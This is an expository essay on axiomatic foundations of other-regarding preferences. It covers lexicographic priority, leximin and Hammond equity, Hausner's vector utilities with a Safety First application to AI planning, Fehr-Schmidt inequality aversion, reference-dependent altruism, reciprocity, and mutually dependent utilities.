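If the weights are positive, as they can be in Harsanyi's theorem, a large enough gain for one person can outweigh any loss to another. Some objectives don't allow such trades. An agent might rank outcomes by how other people fare and use her own welfare only to break ties, or she might give the same strict priority to whoever is worst off. Both rankings follow from short lists of axioms, but the list for prioritizing the worst-off is much more informative.

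### Others first, self second

Let V(x) be an index of other people's welfare in outcome x, and let w(x) be the agent's own welfare. Suppose she meets two requirements:

- If V(x) > V(y), she prefers x to y.
- If V(x) = V(y), she prefers whichever outcome gives her more welfare, and she is indifferent if w(x) = w(y).

For any two outcomes, either one has the higher V or they tie, so the two requirements settle every comparison and only one ranking meets both. This ranking is also transitive. If x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then V is no higher at z than at x, and if V is the same at all three, own welfare orders them. The agent ranks D first among the earlier options, then C, B and A, where A is (10, 0), B is (4, 4), C is (2, 9) and D is (0, 10), with her own welfare listed first.

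This proof is valid, but its two requirements together just state the definition of the ranking, so anyone who doubts the ranking will doubt them too. They also don't determine V. Suppose the others are Bob and Carol, and the agent can bring about (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 10) for them. If V is the sum of their welfare, she chooses (1, 10). If V is the lower of the two levels, she chooses (4, 4), and if V is Bob's welfare alone, she chooses (9, 1). She puts others first in all three cases, so we still need to decide how to weigh the other people against each other.

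A less obvious derivation restricts the comparisons that the ranking may use. It involves the agent and one other person, and assumes strong Pareto. It also assumes that rescaling each person's welfare separately leaves the ranking unchanged, so the ranking makes no comparison between the two. The last assumption is that the agent makes one small sacrifice: she prefers (4, 4) to (5, 3), where her welfare is listed first. We can stretch her scale so that 4 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 10, and shrink the other person's so that 4 becomes 10.001 and 3 becomes 10. Rescaling can't change her preference, so she must also make a much larger sacrifice and prefer (0, 10.001) to (10, 10). The same argument applies to every conflict between the two people, so she always sides with the other person. Strong Pareto settles the remaining pairs, including those in which only her own welfare differs.

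If she had preferred (5, 3), the same argument would have made her always put herself first. She cannot be indifferent, because if (4, 4) tied with (5, 3), rescaling would make (4, 5) tie with (5, 3) too. Then (4, 5) would tie with (4, 4), which violates strong Pareto.

D'Aspremont proves the general version and credits the idea to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A ranking satisfies strong Pareto and allows separate rescaling if and only if it puts people in a fixed order and uses each person's welfare only when everyone earlier in the order is as well off in one outcome as in the other. The economist Louis Gevers remarked that this hierarchy of people "hinges only on their names". There are six such orders for the agent, Bob and Carol, and two of them put the agent last. None of the six ranks outcomes by the sum of Bob's and Carol's welfare levels or by the lower of the two, because both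 of those rules compare Bob with Carol. An agent who puts others first and treats them impartially must therefore be able to compare them with each other, though she never has to compare them with herself.

### Why no utility function represents the ranking

In 1954 Gérard Debreu proved that no assignment of real numbers can represent a lexicographic ranking of the plane. Suppose that the welfare of the agent and of one other person can each take any value from 0 to 10, and that some function u represents the others-first ranking. Writing the agent's welfare first, she prefers (1, r) to (0, r) for each level r of the other person's welfare, so u(0, r) and u(1, r) are the ends of an interval. If s is greater than r, she prefers (0, s) to (1, r), so the whole interval for s lies above the interval for r. Since the intervals don't overlap and each contains a fraction, we can match every real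 number r between 0 and 10 with a different fraction. But Georg Cantor proved that we cannot put these real numbers in a single list, as we can the fractions, so u does not exist.

Banerjee's *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (2018) extends the argument to rankings that compare distributions of welfare between two people by one index, f, and break ties by another, g. The argument works if f gives a different value to each equal distribution, and if uncountably many equal distributions tie on f with an unequal one but differ from it on g. One example ranks pairs by their total and breaks ties by x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), which is larger when a given total is more evenly spread. So no utility function can represent even a utilitarian ranking that uses equality only to break ties.

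The difficulty disappears if there are finitely many outcomes, because we can number them from worst to best. If welfare comes in whole numbers from 0 to 10, a weighted sum also works:

own welfare + 11 × other's welfare.

This gives A 10, B 48, C 101 and D 110, which is the others-first order, because one more unit for the other person adds 11 and the agent can never lose more than 10. If welfare comes in steps of 0.1, the weight has to exceed 100, and the required weight grows without limit as the steps become finer.

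According to *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler 2020), a utility function exists if and only if there is a countable set of outcomes such that, whenever x is better than y, some member of the set lies between them or is exactly as good as one of them. Any finite or countable collection of outcomes meets this condition, since the set can be the whole collection. The others-first ranking of the plane does not, because the set would need a separate member for each of the uncountably many levels of the other person's welfare.

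Even with finitely many outcomes, a weighted sum cannot reproduce this strict priority once the agent faces lotteries. Suppose she ranks lotteries by the other person's expected welfare and uses her own only to break ties. She prefers D to a lottery with a 99% chance of (10, 10) and a 1% chance of A, because the other person expects 10 from D and only 9.9 from the lottery. But the weighted sum is higher for the lottery, at 118.9 against 110. A larger weight on the other person's welfare would correct this case but fail for a small enough chance of A.

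The others-first ranking has no real-valued utility function, but describing it takes only two numbers and a rule about which to compare first. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that lexicographically ordered vectors of real numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking. Rizza obtains utility functions for the lexicographic plane by allowing values outside the real numbers. For instance, if ε is a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number, then other's welfare + ε × own welfare represents the others-first ranking.

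### Hausner's vector utilities

Melvin Hausner proved the corresponding theorem for lotteries, also in 1954. He kept three of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence) and dropped continuity. If there are finitely many outcomes, preferences satisfy these three axioms if and only if, for some list of utility functions u₁, …, u_d, the agent compares lotteries by the expected value of u₁, breaks ties by the expected value of u₂, and so on. Ordinary expected utility is the case d = 1. For the others-first agent, u₁ is V and u₂ is w.

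Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, sketch a proof that shows where the levels come from. Whenever the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, they record the change in each outcome's probability from q to p. By independence, any positive combination of these changes is also an improvement, so the changes form a cone that does not contain zero. Some flat surface through zero has the whole cone on one side of it or touching it, and its slope gives the first utility function. Improvements that lie on the surface are ties for that function. Repeating the step within the surface gives the second function, and so on. Each round reduces the dimension by one, so n outcomes need at most n − 1 levels.

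The utilities are less tightly fixed than in the ordinary theorem. With two levels, ũ₁ and ũ₂ represent the same preferences as u₁ and u₂ if and only if

ũ₁ = au₁ + b and ũ₂ = cu₂ + ku₁ + d,

where a and c are positive and k can be any number. The term ku₁ makes no difference because the agent consults the second level only when u₁ ties. Suppose V is the sum of other people's welfare. An agent who breaks ties by her own welfare then has exactly the same ranking as one who breaks them by total welfare, or even by her own welfare minus five times everyone else's. Her choices cannot reveal which of these she cares about.

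Like the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, Hausner's fix the form of the objective and leave its content open.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend the theorem to sequential decisions, with safety requirements for AI systems in mind. Their agent moves through a series of states, and each step produces an event. They add an axiom called memorylessness: once an event has happened, either the agent ranks possible futures just as she did before, or nothing that follows matters to her. In the first case, her utilities for futures before and after the event represent the same preferences, so Hausner's uniqueness clause relates them. If τ is a sequence of events and e comes before it, then

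u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where r(e) is a vector of rewards. Γ(e) is a matrix that lets a higher-priority component affect a lower-priority one but never the reverse, and it is zero if nothing after e matters.

They state this result for a finite number of levels. But there are infinitely many possible sequences, and Blume and colleagues point out that an infinite set of outcomes may require infinitely many levels unless a further axiom prevents it. For example, an agent could compare the expected length of a sequence, then the expected square of the length, then the expected cube, and so on indefinitely. The finite number of levels must therefore be assumed separately.

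Shakerinava and colleagues obtain exactly two levels with an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery with no chance of it. If continuity holds among the safe lotteries, the agent must maximise the probability of safety and then, among equally safe lotteries, expected utility. In their example, leaving certain states carries a 10% risk of disaster. The agent gives up a high reward in a state where the other route is safer, but heads for the reward in a state where both routes are equally risky.

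If the disaster is serious harm to somebody else, this is a threshold version of putting others first. The agent's own aims have more influence than in the original version, because many plans carry the same risk of harm, or none, and so tie. The axiom still directly imposes strict priority. The theorem adds that the agent must measure safety by its probability and everything else by an expected value.

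Giving up continuity does not make planning much harder. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some fixed, non-random policy is best from every starting state, as in ordinary sequential problems. By contrast, an agent that maximises reward subject to a cap on expected risk may have to randomise, and its best policy can depend on where it starts. They explain that such a cap violates independence as well as continuity. However, their proof assumes that every level discounts the future, so it does not directly cover their Safety First model, in which the probability of safety is not discounted.

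### Leximin and Hammond's equity axiom

Priority for the worst-off, unlike priority for others, depends on people's positions and not on who they are. Leximin, which Amartya Sen proposed in 1970 as a refinement of maximin, compares the lowest levels first, then the second lowest if those tie, and so on up to the best-off. Unlike maximin, it ranks (12, 0) above A. It puts B first, C second, and A and D equal last. For two people, Banerjee's conditions apply to leximin with the lower level as f and the higher as g, so it has no real-valued utility function either.

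Its characterisation rests on Hammond equity, an axiom that Peter Hammond introduced in 1976. According to *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026), it generalises and strengthens a "Weak Equity Axiom" that Sen suggested in 1973. Suppose a change affects only two people, and the worse-off person gains while the better-off person loses, but the first is still worse off than the second. Hammond equity requires the new outcome to be at least as good as the old one. For example, (3, 3.5) must be at least as good as (2, 9).

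*On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) also includes another axiom about inequality, the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. It favours such a change only if the better-off person loses exactly as much as the worse-off person gains. Hammond equity sets no limit on the loss, so it favours the move to (3, 3.5) even though one person gains 1 and the other loses 5.5.

A ranking satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond equity if and only if it is leximin. D'Aspremont first proves this for changes that affect two people. By anonymity, we can list the lower level first in each outcome. Call the outcomes u = (u₁, u₂) and v = (v₁, v₂). If u₁ = v₁, strong Pareto favours the one with the higher second number. If u₁ > v₁ and u₂ ≥ v₂, it favours u. The only difficult case is

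v₁ < u₁ ≤ u₂ < v₂,

where the worst-off person does better in u but the better-off person does better in v. Choose an outcome z whose levels satisfy v₁ < z₁ < z₂ < u₁. By Hammond equity, z is at least as good as v. By strong Pareto, u is better than z because both people gain. So u is better than v, as leximin requires. To compare B with C, for instance, take v = (2, 9), z = (3, 3.5) and u = (4, 4).

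An induction then extends the result to any number of people by breaking a large change into steps that each affect two people. For example, a change from (1, 10, 10) to (2, 3, 3) gives one person a gain of 1 and the other two a loss of 7 each. Hammond equity allows a move from (1, 10, 10) to (1.5, 3, 10), which affects the first two people, and then to (1.8, 3, 3), which affects the first and third. Strong Pareto makes (2, 3, 3) better still.

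### Levels, gains and the choice between leximin and the sum

A utilitarian will not accept Hammond equity, since it already favours the worse-off person however much the better-off one loses. Several results from the 1970s derive leximin without it. They use axioms that the utilitarian sum also satisfies, together with a restriction on which welfare comparisons the ranking may use. Blackorby and colleagues explain that a comparison is meaningful only if every permitted rescaling preserves it.

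| Comparisons between people | Other axioms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Strong Pareto | A fixed order of people |
| Gains only | Strong Pareto, anonymity | The sum |
| Levels only | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity | Leximin |
| Levels and gains | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity | Leximin, or the sum with ties left open |

Suppose we can compare gains but not levels. Then the ranking must stay the same when we add a different constant to each person's numbers. By anonymity, (2, 0) ties with (0, 2). Adding 2 to the agent's numbers and 4 to the other person's shows that (4, 4) ties with (2, 6). Since (2, 9) is better than (2, 6) by strong Pareto, C is better than B. The same steps show that any transfer that keeps the total constant leaves the outcome equally good, so the ranking must follow the sum. Unlike the first characterisation of the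 sum, this one does not assume continuity.

If we can compare levels but not gains, the ranking must stay the same when we apply one increasing function, however uneven, to everybody's numbers. In the conflicts that Hammond equity covers, four levels stand in the order v₁ < u₁ < u₂ < v₂, and an increasing function can turn any four numbers in that order into any other four. So a ranking that puts (3, 3.5) above (2, 9) must also put (2.001, 2.002) above (2, 1,000). Anonymity makes it irrelevant who has which level, and separability makes the levels of unaffected people irrelevant. One such judgement therefore decides all the others, just as one small sacrifice did for the agent who made no comparisons between people. The ranking must favour either the worse-off person every time, which gives leximin, or the better-off person every time, which gives leximax. Leximax starts with the best-off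 person and ranks A and D equal first. Minimal equity excludes it by requiring that the worse-off person not lose every such conflict.

The sum also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so the whole difference between utilitarianism and leximin can come down to which welfare comparisons the ranking may use. D'Aspremont calls this "disturbing". But the disagreement between these theories of justice need not be only about measurement. Someone who can compare both levels and gains may still have moral reasons to ignore one of them, and for that person the restriction is an ethical axiom rather than a fact about measurement.

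R. Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that when the ranking may use both, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity leave two possibilities for three or more people. Either the ranking is leximin, or an outcome with a higher total is always better. In the second case the axioms do not determine how to rank outcomes with equal totals, so an observer could, for example, maximise the sum and break ties by leximin. Adding continuity rules out leximin and such tie-breaks, leaving only the plain sum, as Eric Maskin proved in the same year. Separability is also essential, because a weighted average of the mean and the lowest level satisfies the other conditions.

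### Trivial gains and enormous losses

Strict priority has an obvious drawback. The agent who puts the other person first prefers (0, 10.001) to (10, 10), so she gives up everything for an improvement the other person may not notice. The tie-break rarely protects her, since almost no two real options will tie exactly if other people's welfare can vary by tiny amounts.

Leximin has the same problem on a larger scale. D'Aspremont discusses the objection that it would reject an enormous improvement for a great many people because of an almost imperceptible loss to the worst-off. Applying the rule only when two people's interests conflict does not avoid the problem, because the step-by-step argument above still works. Suppose one person has welfare 1 and a million others have 10. Each step lowers one of the others from 10 to 2 and raises the first person by a billionth. Under Hammond equity,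 every step is acceptable. After a million steps, the worst-off person has gained a thousandth and each of the others has lost 8.

Defenders of leximin can reply that the sum has the opposite fault. It favors taking 9 from someone who has only 10 if a million other people each gain 0.00001, because their gains total 10. Anyone who finds this worse than the previous case has a reason to prefer leximin to the sum, but that doesn't justify accepting both of leximin's extreme verdicts and none in between.

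John Rawls defended his difference principle, which gives priority to the least advantaged, by arguing that it requires us to know only who they are and what they would prefer. If we can compare people's levels but not their gains, we cannot call one person's gain trivial and another's enormous, so nobody can state the objection. This defence works only if we cannot compare gains. Most people who hear the example of the million think they can, and under the theorem of Deschamps and Gevers, the sum is then an alternative.

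The appeal to information is even weaker for the others-first agent. Even if we measure each person's utility on a separate von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, the other person's gain from 10 to 10.001 is one ten-thousandth of the distance from 0 to 10, so we can call it trivial for that person without comparing two people. The ranking can't use this fact because the axioms let it depend only on the welfare levels in the two outcomes being compared. Relative utilitarianism, which measures each person's utility on a 0-to-1 scale, avoids this restriction.

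Another defence is that continuity, unlike completeness and transitivity, is mainly a mathematical convenience. Blume and colleagues report this view and describe an investor who first minimises the chance of ruin and then maximises expected wealth. This policy is coherent, but coherence is a low standard. The investor would still give up any fortune to reduce the chance of ruin by one in a billion, and the same is true of an agent who satisfies Safety First.

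The most promising reply is to limit what receives strict priority. Rawls puts equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and applies the difference principle to what remains, such as income and wealth, rather than ordering welfare in general. Shakerinava and colleagues similarly restrict lexicographic objectives to goals that cannot be traded off, and they concede that such goals may be less common in practice. They compare strict priority for safety with a fixed penalty for risk and with a cap on risk. In their route-planning example, the agent takes a short cut through the unsafe region under a penalty or a cap above zero, but goes around it under strict priority.

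An agent could also keep the priority but ignore small differences. Suppose she treats the other person's welfare as tied whenever it differs by less than 0.5, and compares (3, 10), (2, 10.4) and (1, 10.8). She prefers (3, 10) to (2, 10.4) and (2, 10.4) to (1, 10.8), because her own welfare is higher each time. But she prefers (1, 10.8) to (3, 10), because the difference of 0.8 is large enough to count, so her preferences form a cycle. She can restore transitivity by sorting the other person's welfare into fixed bands, such as 10 to 10.5 and 10.5 to 11, but then a change from 10.499 to 10.5 outweighs any change in her own welfare.

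## Axioms for a person who dislikes unequal outcomes

Leximin gives the agent's own position no special role. In experiments, however, many people compare others with themselves: they resent having less and feel uneasy about having more. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for such a person. If she receives x and one other person receives y, her utility is

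x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0).

Fehr and Schmidt model a person who loses α for each unit by which she is behind someone else and β for each unit by which she is ahead. They assume that 0 ≤ β < 1 and α ≥ β. If there are several other people, she averages her losses over them and ignores any inequality among them.

If we read the four options as payoffs rather than welfare levels, with the agent's first, they have these utilities:

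| Option | Utility | α = 1, β = 0.5 | α = 1, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 10 − 10β | 5 | 2 |
| B (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C (2, 9) | 2 − 7α | −5 | −5 |
| D (0, 10) | −10α | −10 | −10 |

The agent prefers B to A exactly when 4 > 10 − 10β, or β > 0.6. She never ranks C or D first. An agent with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to someone poorer, but in moving from A to B she loses 6 and the other person gains only 4, so she needs a higher β to choose B. Saito (2012), in *Social Preferences under Uncertainty*, notes that Fehr and Schmidt assumed β = 0.6 for 40% of people, who would be indifferent between A and B.

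When the agent is ahead, the formula simplifies to (1 − β)x + βy, so she acts like an altruist who puts weight β/(1 − β) on the other person's payoff. When she is behind, it becomes (1 + α)x − αy, so a higher payoff for the other person makes an option worse for her. With α = 4, she would give up a dollar to reduce a richer person's payoff by $1.25.

This helps explain behaviour in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share s of a fixed sum and the responder either accepts it or leaves both players with nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer, but people often reject low ones. With α = 1, accepting gives the responder a utility of s − (1 − 2s) when s is below a half, so she rejects any share below a third.

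None of the earlier characterisations could have produced this objective. It violates anonymity, because A and D do not tie. It also violates weak Pareto applied to payoffs. With α = 1, the agent prefers B to (5, 10), although both people receive more in (5, 10).

### Separability relative to oneself

Fehr and Schmidt chose their formula because it was simple and fitted experiments. Neilson (2006), in *Axiomatic reference-dependence in behavior toward others and toward risk*, looked for an axiom behind it. Ordinary separability cannot describe these preferences, because the agent's own payoff determines which payoff she prefers for the other person. If she has 4, she would rather the other person had 4 than 9, but if she has 9, she prefers the reverse, provided β is positive.

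Neilson argues against ordinary separability with an example involving an agent and two other people, Bob and Carol. Suppose the agent prefers (60, 60, 60) to (60, 80, 40), where the payoffs are hers, Bob's and Carol's, in that order. Ordinary separability then requires her to prefer (50, 60, 60) to (50, 80, 40). She might reasonably refuse, because equalising Bob's and Carol's payoffs would make her the poorest of the three.

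Neilson's replacement, self-referent separability, describes people by how far they are above or below the agent. It has two parts:

- **If the agent's payoff is the same in both options,** her preference must not change when her payoff changes and the affected people stay the same distance from her. Since she prefers (60, 60, 60) to (60, 80, 40), she must also prefer (50, 50, 50) to (50, 70, 30).
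- **If the agent's payoff differs between the options,** anyone whose distance from her is the same in both must not influence her preference. Suppose she prefers (60, 60, 60) to (70, 40, 70). Carol is level with her in both options, so she must also prefer (60, 60, 60 + k) to (70, 40, 70 + k) for every k.

The proof is a change of variables. We replace the payoffs x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, where x₀ is the agent's own, with x₀ and the differences x₁ − x₀, …, xₙ − x₀. In these new variables, self-referent separability is just ordinary separability. If there are at least three people, preferences are continuous and every variable matters, a theorem of Debreu's then represents the ranking by a sum of separate functions:

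u₀(x₀) + u₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + uₙ(xₙ − x₀).

Conversely, every ranking of this form satisfies the axiom. With only two people, the argument needs an additional condition.

The functions are unique in scale, but the axiom does not determine their shape. Fehr and Schmidt's formula belongs to this family, and so does total payoff, since x₀ + x₁ + x₂ = 3x₀ + (x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₀). Self-referent separability therefore allows inequality aversion but does not require it.

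The axiom also requires that if everyone receives an extra $100, the agent remains exactly as willing to take $20 from Bob and give it to Carol. Some people will reject this because they care more about such a transfer when Carol is destitute. Neilson cites what he describes as weak evidence for the axiom, a 1989 study in which George Loewenstein and colleagues preferred a formula based on differences to one that added up separate terms for each payoff.

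### Reaching the exact formula

Fehr and Schmidt's formula is the case of Neilson's family in which utility is linear in payoffs except for kinks where two people's payoffs are equal. Rohde (2010), in *A preference foundation for Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion*, gives conditions on preferences for exactly this form. Rohde also shows that the formula is a special case of David Schmeidler's rank-dependent utility, a theory of choice under uncertainty in which the weight on a payoff depends on its rank among the possible payoffs. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, people replace the possible states of the world.

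Schmeidler's theory restricts the independence axiom. It requires an agent's preference between two options to stay the same when each is averaged with a third only if the payoffs have the same order in all three options. An agent with α = 1 and β = 0.8 prefers B, which is (4, 4), to A, which is (10, 0). Averaging B and A with (6, 2), in which she is also ahead, gives (5, 3) and (8, 1), and she still prefers the first (3.4 against 2.4). Averaging them with D, which is (0, 10) and puts her behind, gives (2, 7) and (5, 5), and she now prefers the second, although it contains A.

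Saito characterised the formula independently and extended it to lotteries. In his example, two people are stranded on an island, and one of them finds a plank that can carry only one person to safety. Should he agree to toss a coin for it? The toss gives both the same chance but leaves them unequal whichever way it lands. Saito gives weight δ to the Fehr-Schmidt utility of the expected payoffs and weight 1 − δ to the expected Fehr-Schmidt utility of the final payoffs. If the plank is worth 1, the finder agrees to the toss when

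δ > (1 + α − β)/(α + β).

With α = 1 and β = 0.6, δ must exceed 0.875. If β is below 0.5, no value of δ is large enough. Saito's agent can therefore value both the fair chances that Diamond defended and the equal outcomes in Myerson's example, but she violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom if δ is positive and she cares about inequality.

These theorems do not fix the values of α and β. In Saito's version, the agent can even have a different α and β for each of the other people, although her preferences determine all of them uniquely.

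The theorems also take the comparison group as given. Fehr and Schmidt call its choice "ultimately an empirical question" and assume that people in a laboratory compare themselves with the other participants. This choice can matter more than the parameters. With α = 1 and β = 0.8, the agent chooses B over A if she compares herself only with the other person. If she also compares herself with a third person who has 20 in both options, A is worth 1 and B is worth −4, so she chooses A. With this third person included, she would choose A for any permitted values of α and β, because moving from A to B puts her even further behind the third person.

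### Altruism relative to a reference point

We could instead keep ordinary separability and derive concern about fairness from another source. Breitmoser and Vorjohann did this in *Welfare-Based Altruism* (2018), which they revised as *Fairness-based Altruism* (2022). They regard separability as the axiom that makes an agent altruistic, since it lets her care about each person's welfare as a function of that person's own payoff.

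By separability, a sum of functions vᵢ(xᵢ) represents the agent's ranking. Breitmoser and Vorjohann add scaling invariance, which requires that in some contexts, multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The sums before and after multiplication then represent the same preferences, so for each scaling factor c, vᵢ(cxᵢ) must equal a positive multiple of vᵢ(xᵢ) plus a constant. Only powers and logarithms satisfy this equation.

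The rest depends on how the agent responds to context, meaning the range of possible payoffs and what happens by default. If her ranking of payoffs is the same in every context, she maximises a weighted sum of powers of the payoffs, which economists call CES altruism (for constant elasticity of substitution). Suppose instead that she brackets narrowly, so that she disregards background income that people receive whatever she does. With two further axioms about how changes of context combine and how gradually preferences respond to them, she maximises

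w₁v(x₁ − r₁) + … + wₙv(xₙ − rₙ),

where wᵢ is the weight on person i and rᵢ is that person's reference point. The reference points depend linearly on the lowest payoffs people can receive and on their default payoffs. The function v has the form used in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice. In its usual version, people feel losses more strongly than gains, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before.

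For example, suppose the agent gives herself and the other person equal weight, and values a gain of g at √g and a loss of g at −2√g. If both reference points are 0, she chooses C, which scores 4.41 against 4 for B. If both are 4, perhaps because B is the default, she chooses B, which scores 0 against −0.59 for C and −1.55 each for A and D. She chooses B in this case even though her formula has no term that compares her payoff with the other person's.

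The model can also explain why some people give when they cannot take, but take when they can. In one of Breitmoser and Vorjohann's examples, an agent holds 15 tokens and has a reference point of 10, while the recipient holds 5 and has a reference point of 5. If the agent puts a weight of 0.2 on the recipient's welfare and cannot take anything, she gives a small amount. She still gives if she can take only one token, because the first token below the recipient's reference point lowers the recipient's welfare the most, but if she can take all five, she takes them.

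### The reanalysis of giving experiments

Breitmoser and Vorjohann tested the model on nine published experiments, with 981 subjects, 83 treatments and about 6,500 decisions. All nine used versions of the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the recipient has no say. In some, the recipient started with money or the dictator could take from them. In one, dictators could leave before the recipient learned about the game.

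Breitmoser and Vorjohann compared CES altruism with three models that each had four parameters per subject. One added the pleasure of giving ("warm glow") and the discomfort of taking ("cold prickle") to CES altruism, one added Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for being behind or ahead, and one was their own. They estimated each model's parameters for each subject in three large experiments (one standard, one in which recipients had endowments and one that allowed taking), then used the estimates to predict choices in the other experiments.

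| Model | Misfit, original data | Misfit, new data | Predictions compared with CES, in 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES altruism | 5,840 | 27,404 | – |
| CES plus warm glow and cold prickle | 5,355 | 28,075 | Better in 3, worse in 9 |
| CES plus inequality penalties | 5,454 | 27,448 | Significantly better in 2, significantly worse in 4 |
| Reference-dependent altruism | 5,036 | 26,674 | Better in 12, significantly in 9 |

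Lower numbers are better. All three extensions fitted the original data better than CES altruism, but only reference-dependent altruism predicted new choices better overall.

This is good evidence that reference points affect giving, but weaker evidence against Fehr and Schmidt's formula. In standard dictator games, the model with inequality penalties predicted choices as well as reference-dependent altruism did (9,094 against 9,093). It did worse in games with endowments or options to take money or exit, where people rarely equalised payoffs. Breitmoser and Vorjohann also left out ultimatum and public-goods games, which Fehr and Schmidt designed their formula to explain. Every game had only two players, so the data don't cover how people divide money between two others, the case Neilson used to question ordinary separability.

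The reference points seem fragile. Some experimenters told subjects that the money belonged to one of the players, while others described it neutrally. When Breitmoser and Vorjohann allowed the strength of the reference points to vary between experiments, the misfit on new data fell to 25,740, a larger improvement than the one from CES altruism to their original model.

### A weight that depends on the other player

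Someone who repays kindness may rank the same two outcomes differently depending on how the other person has behaved. Segal and Sobel's *Tit for Tat* (1999) derives an objective for such a person from Harsanyi's theorem. In a two-player game, each player has a selfish expected utility function. Given the opponent's strategy, she also ranks her own strategies, including random mixtures of them, and the ranking satisfies continuity and independence.

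The axiom that connects the two rankings is self-interest: if two of her strategies give the opponent the same expected utility, she prefers the one that gives her more. If both strategies give both players the same expected utilities, she must therefore be indifferent. This is Pareto indifference, with the player's ranking of her own strategies in place of the observer's ranking. By Harsanyi's theorem, she maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, and self-interest allows us to set her own weight to 1:

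u₁ + a·u₂.

The weight a can depend on the game and on the opponent's strategy. It can also be negative, because no axiom requires her to welcome the opponent's gains.

If we read the four options as pairs of selfish utilities, a player with a = 1 chooses C. If the opponent's hostility lowers a to −1/2, she chooses A, and she would prefer (3, 1) to B to hurt the opponent. But no weight leads her to choose B, just as no value of γ did earlier. A Fehr-Schmidt agent can choose B because her weight on the other person changes with who is ahead.

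Segal and Sobel (2008), in *A Characterization of Intrinsic Reciprocity*, connect the weight a to how nice the opponent is. Their condition, reciprocal altruism, requires roughly that a player who would make some sacrifice to benefit an opponent would make the same sacrifice for the same benefit if the opponent were nicer. If her preferences determine the weights uniquely, this condition implies that a is larger exactly when the opponent is nicer.

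Her preferences determine *a* if her strategies can produce a two-dimensional range of utility pairs, but they may not if she has only two strategies. For example, if she chooses A over B, we learn only that *a* is below 1.5.

The theorem also does not specify what counts as nice. Segal and Sobel's 1999 paper suggests ranking an opponent's strategies by the highest utility they allow the player to reach, or by the lowest utility she could end up with. A strategy that offers her a chance of a large gain but exposes her to a large loss is nice by the first standard and nasty by the second.

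### When separability axioms conflict

Ordinary and self-referent separability both prevent unaffected people from influencing a choice, but they define "unaffected" differently. Suppose again that the agent chooses between A and B, and that a third person has 20 in both. Ordinary separability rules out any influence from this person because their payoff does not change, while self-referent separability allows it because their lead over the agent grows from 10 in A to 16 in B. If the third person had 4 in both options instead, the agent with α = 1 and β = 0.8 would choose B (4 against 3.6), so her choice depends on a payoff she cannot affect.

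An agent who accepts both axioms must give up her aversion to inequality. By ordinary separability, the rate at which she trades Bob's payoff against Carol's cannot depend on her own. By self-referent separability, that rate must stay the same when all three payoffs rise by the same amount. Only linear and exponential functions of Bob's and Carol's payoffs meet both requirements. With exponential functions, however, the rate at which she trades her own payoff against Bob's would depend on how far Carol is from her, which self-referent separability rules out. Her objective must therefore be

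h(x₀) + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂,

where h is some continuous function and c₁ and c₂ are fixed weights. She cannot prefer (60, 60, 60) to both (60, 80, 40) and (60, 40, 80), since one preference requires c₂ to be larger than c₁ and the other requires the reverse.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula has this form only if α and β are both zero, which makes the agent selfish. Each separability axiom is reasonable by itself, but an agent who adopts the ordinary one can no longer treat being ahead of or behind other people as a reason to choose differently.

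## Caring about other people's utility when they care about yours

With the objectives so far, we could write down the other person's payoff or welfare without knowing the agent's own utility. That may be impossible when people care about each other. A mother is happier when her son is happy, and he is happier when she is, so we cannot calculate either utility first. Economists call altruism pure, or non-paternalistic, if it responds to the other person's total utility, including their concern for others. A pure altruist never, for someone's own good, overrides that person's wishes. We need to know whether the equations that define these utilities have a solution before we can ask how much weight a pure altruist should give to other people's utilities.

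### Romeo and Juliet

Theodore Bergstrom turned this problem into a puzzle in 1989. In *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. They have "abdominal hedonimeters" and wear flimsy clothing, so each can see how happy the other is. Let c₁ be the amount Romeo eats and c₂ the amount Juliet eats, and suppose that

U₁ = c₁ + aU₂ and U₂ = c₂ + bU₁.

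Substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = c₁ + ac₂ + abU₁. If ab is not 1, it follows that

U₁ = (c₁ + ac₂)/(1 − ab),

and similarly U₂ = (c₂ + bc₁)/(1 − ab).

If we read the four options A (10, 0), B (4, 4), C (2, 9) and D (0, 10) as plates of spaghetti, with Romeo's first, three pairs of weights give these results:

| a | b | Romeo's utility | Juliet's utility | Romeo's choice | Juliet's choice |
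|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33c₁ + 0.67c₂ | 0.67c₁ + 1.33c₂ | A | C or D |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2c₁ + 4c₂ | 0.5c₁ + 2c₂ | C or D | D |
| 2 | 2 | −0.33c₁ − 0.67c₂ | −0.67c₁ − 0.33c₂ | A | D |

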